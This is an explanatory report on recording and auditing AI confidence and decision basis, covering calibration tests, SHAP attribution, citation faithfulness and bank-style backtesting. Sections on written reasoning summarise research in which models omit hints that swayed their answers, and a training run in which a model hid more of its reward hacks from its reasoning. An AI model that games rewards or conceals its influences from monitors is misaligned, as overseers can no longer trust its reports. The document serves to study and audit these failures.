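ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that commercial interfaces often restrict token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get them for GPT-4o but not for OpenAI's o3, and DeepSeek's were unusable. Choosing a model with public weights doesn't always help. Sadi and colleagues used five such models through a hosting service that had a field for token probabilities and returned it empty every time. A deployer that needs these figures may have to run the model on its own computers.

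The vendor can also replace the model. A housing agency that has used 1,000 checked claims to recalibrate the model's stated confidence would have to repeat the work for each new version, since the old correction may no longer fit.

### Where a recorded figure is informative

A confidence figure is most worth recording when it comes from a classifier that makes the same kind of decision many times, chooses from a few fixed answers, and has recently been tested for calibration on the deployer's own cases. Eligibility systems, credit models and tablet inspection systems can meet these conditions. A language model can come close if it gives short answers to a repeated question, such as whether a payslip shows income above the limit, and somebody has tested its stated confidence on that question.

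Inflated confidence figures are still worth logging if they rank outputs well, since they can guide which outputs to check, provided that nobody reads them as probabilities. AUROC measures how well they rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. If it is close to 0.5 on the deployer's own cases, the confidence figures add nothing to the log and may falsely reassure readers.

There is currently little reason to record a single confidence figure for a long document or a long agent task. A record of the sources and steps behind the work would be more useful, as it was to the researchers at Epoch AI.

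For claim 48213, the figure of 0.62 would be worth keeping. But according to the test results in the table of bins, outputs in that range were right only half the time. An appeals officer could learn this only if the log also identified the method that produced the figure and the most recent calibration test. These two details take up almost no space because they are the same for every claim until the model changes.

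## Can the basis of an output be recorded truthfully?

Software can log exactly what information a system received, but nobody can log with the same certainty how the system used it. A "basis" field could hold any of three things, which readers can trust to different degrees.

| Kind of basis | Example for claim 48213 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Given: what the system received | The income record of March 2024 | Exact, if the software logs it properly |
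| Stated: what the system's own text gives as its grounds | "Your income is above the limit", in a letter that a language model wrote | Testimony, which may be incomplete or wrong |
| Actual: what produced the output | The income figure raised the score by 0.24 | An estimate that depends on the method |

A classifier such as the housing system returns only scores, so its outputs have no stated basis unless someone adds a language model to write one.

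### What the system was given

To assess claim 48213, the agency's software has to fetch records from databases, and it can log which records it fetched and from which databases. The agency may later update a record, so the log entry needs a version number and a date.

It could also include a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes a digit of the income figure, the code changes. An appeals officer with a copy of the file can use the hash to check that it is the one the system used, but can't use it to restore a file the agency has deleted.

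A provider can log the instructions, passages found by a search tool, and results from other software that a language model receives, but the model may not follow them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines this problem in three older models, using sources that they tended to contradict. It found that Claude Sonnet, in 65% of its reasoning on these sources, argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an answer that departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to override the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81%. A log of the documents supplied would have been accurate for all three models, but a reader who assumed that the answers were based on those documents would often have been wrong.

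### How SHAP divides a score among the inputs

Engineers often estimate the actual basis of a classifier's output with feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Draft Annex 22 would have medicine manufacturers record contributing features during testing. SHAP, a widely used method from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is based on a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

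Suppose the housing system has only two inputs, recorded income and household size. Without either, the best available figure would be the average score for "not eligible" across all claims, say 0.30. For claim 48213, adding only income would raise the figure to 0.50, adding only household size would raise it to 0.34, and adding both would raise it to 0.62. The two inputs together add 0.32, but each one's share depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages the shares over the possible orders.

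| Order | Income adds | Household size adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Household size first | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.08 |

For any number of inputs n, the contribution of input i is:

contribution of i = sum over all sets S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

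Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only this formula has all three of these properties: the contributions plus the starting average equal the score, a missing input's contribution is zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to give that input more effect.

Thirty inputs can form more than a billion sets, so software usually tests a sample of them or uses shortcuts suited to a particular type of model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that rerunning KernelSHAP, which uses sampling, on an unchanged case shifts the contributions.

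Inputs that carry the same information cause a deeper problem. Imagine a simpler model that uses only the agency's income figure, and whose score again moves from 0.30 to 0.62. The claim file also contains the tax office's copy of that figure, which always matches but which the model ignores. One version of SHAP calculates the expected score given only the tax office's copy. Because the copy reveals the income, that score is 0.62, and each field gets a contribution of 0.16. Another version changes the copy while holding the agency's figure fixed, finds no effect, and attributes the whole 0.32 to the agency's figure. If the claimant asked whether tax data had influenced her refusal, the agency could cite SHAP to say that it accounted for half the change in her score or that it had no effect.

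Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that these two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. They also warn against reading attributions as causes, and propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report alongside attributions.

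Neither version of SHAP would reveal the main problem with claim 48213. If the record's age is not a model input, the income figure gets the same contribution whether the record is a week or two years old.

### How often attribution methods disagree

SHAP has many competitors, such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the scores for slightly altered versions of a case. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on images, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 would mean identical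 rankings.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements at work. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it. In a separate online study, 86% of responses about how to settle a disagreement either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or indicated that the respondent didn't know.

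US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, but two respectable explanation methods could produce different principal reasons for the same applicant. A lender free to choose its method after seeing the results could pick the explanation that looked best.

The recorded basis for an output can also depend on how a provider codes its data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared models given a person's exact age with models given a coarser form of it. The predicted category changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but the SHAP contributions changed materially in a large majority. Two agencies could therefore make nearly the same decisions and log different grounds for them.

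An attribution can still be worth logging, since it may show that a model relies on something absurd, like the reflection in the tablet-inspection example. But the log should identify the method, its settings and the reference data behind the starting average. The provider should also settle on all three before anyone sees the results.

### Changing an input and running the system again

Changing an input is a more direct way to find out whether it mattered. A technician who still has version 4.1 and the March claim file could replace the old income figure with the claimant's true income and rerun the claim. If the score for "not eligible" fell from 0.62 to 0.05, the refusal depended on the old figure. This test would probably help an appeals officer more than a list of contributions.

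The test can miss a cause when another cause would produce the same output. If a file contains two payslips showing the same income, removing one may not change the output, even though removing both would.

For language models, the tester has to run each version many times, because answers vary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model.

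An investigation of this kind cost roughly $1 to $2. An agency could afford that for disputed decisions, though probably not for every entry in a log of millions. The rerun results are measurements, but the agent also writes an explanation of them, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of those explanations to be partly wrong. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal calculations, but none helped an AI predict which changes to the input would alter the model's behaviour.

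*Thought Branches* (2025) applies a similar approach to written reasoning. It restarts a model's reasoning from different points to try to locate where a hint in the question shifts the final answer.

All these tests require a record of the exact input, the model version and its settings. A log that allows a later rerun is therefore more useful for estimating the actual basis of a decision than a log containing a finished explanation.

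### Citations that support a claim and citations that explain it

A language model that answers from documents can attach a citation to each statement. A reader can then check whether the cited document supports the statement, but even if it does, the model may not have used that document to produce the statement.

Suppose a language model drafts the housing refusal letter and writes "Your income is above the limit", citing the March 2024 record. The record supports that sentence, at least for 2024. But the model may have written it because a caseworker's note in the file read "over limit", and then cited the document that best supported it. An appeals officer who checked only the citation would not learn that the note had influenced the letter.

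The sources an AI system cites often don't even support its output. In a 2025 study of medical questions, Kevin Wu and colleagues found that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search did not support about 30% of its statements. In a review published later that year by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists checked about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them. Newer models may make fewer of these errors.

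Fewer researchers have measured whether models use the sources they cite. Jonas Wallat and colleagues tried to in 2024 and concluded that up to 57% of citations in their tests could be unfaithful, meaning the model had matched a document to a statement it would have made anyway.

A log can usefully record whether a cited document supports a statement, because anyone can check this later with only the statement and the document. The log could record who or what made the check and the result, but it could not truthfully present the citation as the reason for the output.

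### Whether written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning accurately records what an answer rested on, researchers plant hints. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model chooses C only when the hint is present, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

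Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 models with public weights. These models mentioned the hint in 70% of the 10,276 answers it had influenced. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models mentioned a supposedly leaked answer key 79% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

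These percentages depend heavily on method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly double Anthropic's, probably because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention, and possibly because the model had been updated. A second way of grading the 12 models raised their average from 70% to 83%. A provider that quoted such a figure for its own model would need to explain its method.

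The final answer is a much poorer record than the reasoning. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An agency that logged only answers would lose most of this information, and some vendors don't give customers the full reasoning.

Models also mention an influence less often when it comes through a software tool or from raw records, as evidence usually does in an office system. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and asked for views on related questions. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor it. All 15 models mentioned this less often when the information came from a software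 tool than when identical text appeared in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

Instructions did not reliably fix this. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages for only seven of the 15, and in some of those cases it did so because reporting got worse for messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points. The test dealt with opinions, so the rates could be different for income records, but regulators could not assume that systems ordered to "state their sources" would do so completely.

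Written reasoning arguably deserves more credit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no effect. Every explanation leaves something out, so omitting one influence doesn't make the rest false. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such hints much more often than models without that training. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence for investigators, who can follow up on what it mentions, but weak evidence that nothing else affected the output.

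### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. Because the penalty covered the reasoning, the model could avoid it either by hacking less or by mentioning its hacks less.

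To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Characteristics of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
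| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had probably grown, although someone who counted only the open discussion of shortcuts would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from 112 to about 459.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The evidence comes from one small run, so the effect could be larger or smaller in other models. Even at the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

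Pressure during training made the reasoning in this episode less truthful. Storing the reasoning afterwards puts no such pressure on the model, so the episode does not show that logging makes reasoning less truthful. A recording rule could have that effect only if it led developers to train on the records' contents.

Suppose a regulator fines a housing agency because its logs contain sentences such as "the income data are old, but the claim can still be refused". The agency complains to its provider, which trains the next version until such sentences disappear. The logs would look better, but old data might cause as many wrong refusals as before. A regulator could reduce this risk by basing penalties on the decisions and the data behind them, and treating candid reasoning as a lead to investigate.

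Some training on reasoning may make it easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carried information about their outputs, without penalising particular content. This worked in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative. A rule against all training on reasoning would therefore be too broad.

Written reasoning may also become less useful even without such a mistake. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and control what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become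 more capable. A log format that relied on written reasoning to record an output's basis could therefore become less informative with each new model.

### What a truthful basis field could contain

A truthful basis field would consist mostly of facts the software already has when it runs. For claim 48213, the field might look like this.

| Field | Example | What the field does not establish |
|---|---|---|
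| Inputs supplied | Income record, version 2, last updated March 2024, with its hash | That the output depended on the record |
| Inputs missing | No payslip from the past 12 months | That a payslip would have changed the result |
| System | Version 4.1 and its settings | That the system was suitable for this claim |
| Stated grounds, if any | The letter's text and citations, marked as the model's own statement | That the grounds are true or complete |
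| Estimated influence, if calculated | Income +0.24, household size +0.08, with the SHAP version and reference data | That the inputs were correct, or that they caused the result |

The first three rows suit every entry because they are exact and easy to record. An agency could add the estimated influence when somebody disputes a decision, if it has kept what it needs for a rerun.

The names of the fields matter as much as their contents. An accurate list of inputs becomes a doubtful claim under the heading "reasons for decision". The fuller log entry for the housing claim made this mistake by calling the income record the "basis" of the refusal, when the agency knew only that the system had received the record. The label "inputs supplied" would have been accurate and just as useful to the appeals officer.

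## What could an auditor do with recorded confidence and basis?

Recorded confidence lets an auditor test whether a system is as accurate as that confidence implies, and a record of its inputs helps show where it isn't. Some checks need only the log, but the most useful ones also need correct answers to compare with the outputs, and these are often harder to get than the log. Bank supervisors have run this kind of test since the late 1990s, using trading losses as the correct answers.

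### Testing a stated confidence of 0.90

Suppose an auditor has staff re-examine 1,000 housing-benefit outputs that the system logged with a confidence of 0.90. For each claim, the staff collect fresh evidence and work out what the right answer was on the day of the decision. They find that 780 of the outputs were right.

A well-calibrated system would have got about 900 right, with some variation due to luck. The standard error gives the typical size of that variation:

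standard error = √(1,000 × 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 9.5

A result within two standard errors of 900, roughly 881 to 919, would be unremarkable. The actual result is more than 12 standard errors below 900, so the system is clearly overconfident.

With 20 outputs, of which 16 were right, the auditor could not tell whether the system was well calibrated. The 80% accuracy is close to the 78% in the larger sample, but a well-calibrated system would get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of such samples. A system that was right 78% of the time overall would get 16 or more right in about 54% of them.

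These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If a single failed data update caused most of the 220 errors, the 1,000 outputs contain less information than 1,000 independent outputs would. The auditor should therefore look for a shared cause before drawing conclusions about the system in general.

### How many outputs to re-examine

Re-examining a claim costs staff time, so an auditor needs to know the smallest useful sample. Say the stated confidence is 0.90 and the auditor wants to detect a true accuracy of 80%. Two choices fix the sample size. The auditor will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, which puts the alarm line 1.96 standard errors below 90%. The auditor also wants an 80% chance of catching the problem, so the line must be 0.84 standard errors above 80%. These two distances have to fill the gap of 0.10 between the stated and true figures:

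0.10 = 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) / √n + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20) / √n

Solving for n gives 86 claims. In general, for a stated confidence p₀ and a true accuracy p₁:

n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Claims to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80% | 86 |
| 0.90 | 85% | 316 |
| 0.90 | 88% | about 1,850 |
| 0.62 | 50% | 131 |

Large gaps are cheap to find and small ones are expensive, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

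The last row applies to claim 48213. In the housing system's test data, 50 claims had an average confidence of 0.62. A well-calibrated system would get 31 of them right on average, but this one got only 25 right. A well-calibrated system would do that badly about 6% of the time. The provider has good reason to suspect that the system is overconfident on such claims, but it would need to re-examine more of them to be fairly sure.

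Real logs contain many different scores, so an auditor needs even more cases. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated a model whose scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Detecting an average miscalibration of two percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only gaps above ten points were reliably detectable. The paper also warns that expected calibration error is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, so a positive figure alone does not show miscalibration. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) tested simulated forecasts of averages and found that even 50,000 cases gave only about a 60% chance of detecting the smallest miscalibration it tested. A small agency may never process enough claims to detect a gap that small, though gaps of ten points or more matter most to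 claimants.

An auditor can test all the scores at once with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, one of several that the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes. The auditor groups outputs by confidence and compares the number correct in each group with the number expected. The auditor then squares each difference, divides it by the variance expected from chance, and adds up the results. The housing system's 1,000 test claims fell into three groups. If every claim takes its group's average confidence, the groups contribute about 3.1, 14.6 and 2.7, for a total of 20.4. A well-calibrated system would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

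The housing system therefore fails the test, mainly because its confidence scores for the middle group were too low. An auditor who reported only the failure might leave managers believing that every score was too high.

### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score needs no groups, so it suits logs in which almost every output has a different figure:

Brier score = (1 / N) × sum over all outputs of (stated confidence − outcome)²

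The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 1,000 outputs logged at 0.90, each of the 780 right answers adds 0.01 and each of the 220 wrong ones adds 0.81, for an average score of 0.186. If the system had stated 0.78 for all of them, the score would have been 0.172. The difference of about 0.014 is the square of the 0.12 gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and comes from poor calibration. The remaining 0.172 reflects how poorly the system separated right answers from wrong ones.

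Because the score mixes the two, an auditor should not use it alone to compare agencies. A second agency with difficult claims might state 0.62 every time and be right 62% of the time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.236, worse than the overconfident system's. The score is better for comparing two versions of a system on the same claims. It also gives a provider no reason to inflate its figures, because honest ones score best on average.

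### Finding the claims that cause the gap

Suppose the log also includes the date of each income record. The auditor can then split the 1,000 outputs with a recorded confidence of 0.90 by the age of the income record.

| Income record | Outputs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months old | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| Over 12 months old | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |

The stated confidence was correct for claims with recent records, and the whole gap came from claims with old ones. Without the dates, the provider might have lowered every 0.90 to 0.78, which would have been too low for claims with recent records and still much too high for those with old ones. Because the dates were recorded, the agency knows to ask for a new payslip when the record is old.

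An auditor who tests enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. If a system is well calibrated and the auditor tests 40 groups at the 5% level, two will fail on average. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) proposes a test that accounts for this. It trains a second model on part of the audit data to predict where the stated probabilities are wrong. It then ranks the remaining cases by predicted error and adds up their actual errors in that order. The position of the peak in the running total indicates the size of the badly calibrated group, and a simulation shows how high the peak could be by chance. Using separate data for training and testing keeps false alarms at the chosen rate but leaves fewer cases for the test.

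The same kind of running total can reveal drift when the auditor adds up the errors in date order. Suppose staff re-examine 100 outputs logged at 0.90 each month and find 91, 89, 90, 85, 85 and 85 right over six months. The standard error is 3, so none of the last three months is alarming by itself. But the running total of differences from 90 is +1, 0, 0, −5, −10, −15, and the steady fall suggests something changed in the fourth month. The auditor could then check the log for a new model version or an income feed that had stopped updating.

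### Checking human review and cited documents

An auditor can make some checks without knowing the correct answer. If the provider's instructions require refusals with confidence below 0.70 to go to a senior officer, the auditor can list those refusals and look for the officer's entry on each. If the log contains 600 such refusals and only 540 have an entry, the other 60 breach the instructions, whether or not the refusals were correct.

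The auditor should also look at scores close to the threshold. If scores of 0.68 and 0.69 become rare after an update while 0.70 and 0.71 become common, the provider may have adjusted the system to reduce the number of reviews.

An entry from a senior officer doesn't prove that the review was any good. If senior officers changed six of the 540 refusals, but an auditor re-examines a random 100 of them and finds that 35 are still wrong, the reviews are catching very few errors. The times in the log may help explain why, for example if one officer approved 50 refusals in ten minutes.

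For outputs that cite documents, the auditor can take a random sample of entries and try to retrieve each cited document. If the log includes a hash of the document, the auditor can also check that the retrieved version is the one cited. Someone then has to read the document and judge whether it supports the statement. If all 200 citations in a sample pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all citations would fail.

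It is unclear whether any outside auditor has yet tested a deployed AI system's logged confidence in these ways. Reviewers have found serious problems without logged confidence. The drug company whose AI tool never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk discovered this by comparing sites, and the share of flagged claims that turned out to be wrong revealed the weakness of the UK benefits department's review tool. Neither review could establish whether the system gave any warning, which confidence figures might have shown.

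### How bank supervisors test daily loss forecasts

The best working precedent comes from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors whose standards national authorities put into law. A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital against losses, and it may calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor approves. A lower risk estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so it has a reason to underestimate its risk. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) set out a test to counter that incentive.

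Each day the model produces a value-at-risk figure, an amount that the day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. If the figure is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, the day counts as an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three.

The number of exceptions affects the multiplier that the supervisor applies to the model's risk figure when setting capital.

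| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off worked. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind that choice, and readers can use them to calculate the chance of landing in each zone.

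| Days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine each year. They would miss 78% of the models that cover only 97% of days if they waited for ten exceptions. That shortfall in coverage is substantial, because a bank with such a model would have to raise its risk figure by nearly 25% to cover 99% of days if daily results followed a normal distribution.

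In the yellow zone, the supervisor generally raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank must document and explain every exception. The committee treats a fault in the model's basic integrity, such as a computer dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225, as more serious than a market shock that nearly all models would have missed. Separate tests of each trading unit can help trace a problem to its source. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, with an exemption only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in market behaviour that causes many exceptions at once.

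### What has changed since 1996

The Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, keeps the 250 days and the zone boundaries but calls the middle zone amber. The multipliers are lower, but the penalties are almost the same in proportion, and the red zone still raises the multiplier by a third.

Some of the changes make the test stricter. Banks now compare the forecast with both the actual profit or loss and what it would have been if they had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. They count exceptions for each and use the larger total. A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce the forecast or the result, so missing records don't help the bank. Any trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must use the standard formula for capital instead of the bank's model.

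Unfortunately, supervisors no longer test the figure that determines capital. The capital requirements chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, while back-testing still uses value-at-risk. A model could produce the right number of exceptions and still underestimate the losses on those days.

Adoption has been slow. The new market-risk rules start in the EU on 1 January 2027, and in June the Commission adopted relief for the first three years, subject to objections from Parliament or the Council (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). US regulators proposed moving to expected shortfall too in March (Federal Reserve, *Fact Sheet on Proposals*, 2026). The test may also cover fewer desks than it once did, because risk managers expect only a limited number to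 use internal models even after the latest reforms (Wilkes, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, 2026).

### Applying the Basel test to housing claims

The arithmetic works for any repeated forecast with a stated confidence. Each year, an auditor could re-examine 250 outputs logged at 0.90 confidence and expect 25 errors. Under the Basel Committee's definitions, the yellow zone would start at 33 errors and the red zone at 44. The overconfident housing system, which is wrong on 22% of such outputs, would make about 55 errors and fall in the red zone.

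Outcome data like a bank's is harder to get. A bank knows by the evening how much it has lost, which it has to calculate anyway, and it gets a result for every forecast. The main disputes are over details such as fees and trades made during the day, which the Basel Committee could settle with a definition. The bank also records its forecast before it knows the result. A housing agency can do the same if it logs confidence at the time of each decision, but it has to pay staff to find out whether each refusal was right.

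### Outcomes that nobody sees

An agency that uses appeals as its source of correct answers to save money can find individual mistakes but will learn very little about the system's calibration. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refused claimants appeal and 50 of them win. The agency knows that 50 refusals were right and 50 were wrong. The other 900 might all have been right or all wrong, so the system's accuracy on these refusals could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

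Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label, or correct answer. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, in which doctors order the definitive test for only some patients and so misjudge the accuracy of a cheaper test.

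Lending is a harder case than housing benefit because a lender can see whether accepted borrowers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which every case a model accepts turns out well. A lender's data would then contain only successes, however wrong the model was about the people it refused. The paper proves that learning only from accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

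Statistical corrections help only if their assumptions hold. Reject inference, for example, uses the results of accepted applicants to estimate how refused applicants like them would have done. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses a version of it, but notes that average error can't be determined from the observed cases without further assumptions. If a lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, it has no borrowers like them to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything that influenced the decision. They suggest filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but they may agree because they share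 a prejudice.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) applies this idea to a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where the agency learns the outcome of a report only if a worker looks into it. In simulations, the methods that learned from outcomes became less accurate when outcomes for dismissed reports were missing.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. The paper comments on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed methods for estimating performance under these conditions and tried them in a criminal justice case.

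Rechecking a random sample avoids the problem for housing benefit, because staff can investigate what a woman's income and household were on 3 March even if she never appealed. A lender could get comparable evidence only by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse and bearing the extra losses.

### Slow and disputed answers

Some outcomes are known too late to be useful to an auditor. If a court uses a model to predict whether people will reoffend within two years, an auditor has to wait two years to test this month's confidence figures, and by then the court may have replaced the model.

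Other answers never become certain. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes the patient's outcome. For patients whose outcome is unknown, it evaluates models against experts' guesses about what would have happened. It reports these results separately from those for patients with known outcomes. An auditor could likewise report separately on housing claims that re-examiners find too close to decide.

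Errors by the re-examiners can also distort a calibration test. Suppose the housing system is perfectly calibrated at 0.90, but the staff who check its outputs are wrong 5% of the time. They will mark 95% of the correct outputs and 5% of the incorrect ones as correct, so the system's measured accuracy will be 86%. With 1,000 outputs, about 860 would be marked correct, more than four standard errors below the expected 900, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the system was overconfident. Having two people check each claim independently would give some idea of the error rate, though both could make the same mistake.

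Systematic errors in the answers are worse than random ones. If re-examiners routinely disbelieve self-employed claimants, a system that does the same will appear well calibrated. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, nobody can detect biased labels from observational data alone, because a difference between groups might be real or might come from how people assigned the labels. The paper says investigating the problem will almost always require experts in the field.

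### Logs under the control of the audited organisation

The organisation being audited usually produces the log. It could leave out embarrassing entries, fill in confidence figures afterwards or log only the easy claims. The auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with something the organisation can't easily change, such as the number of refusal letters it posted. Sending a copy of each entry to an outside body as soon as it is written would make later changes easier to detect, but would not reveal a figure that was false from the start.

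Under a rule like Basel's on missing data, an agency would have to count every sampled entry without a confidence figure as an error, which would give it a strong reason to keep the log complete. The auditor must choose the sample, preferably at random and after the agency has handed over the log, so that the agency can't tidy up the claims it expects the auditor to inspect.

If logs are deleted too soon, an auditor may be unable to run the test. The Basel test uses 12 months of data, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. An auditor who visited once a year could find half the year's entries gone, including those for refusals whose appeals had only just finished.

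### When a record is sufficient

Accountants have a test for whether a file contains enough information. It appears in *AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. Under the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an auditor's file must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand what the auditor did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The test comes from a standard for government audits, according to background material to *AS 1215*.

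The standard covers auditors' files on their own work, so it applies to AI logs only by analogy. But the problems are similar, because in both cases an outsider has to judge a conclusion from someone else's records.

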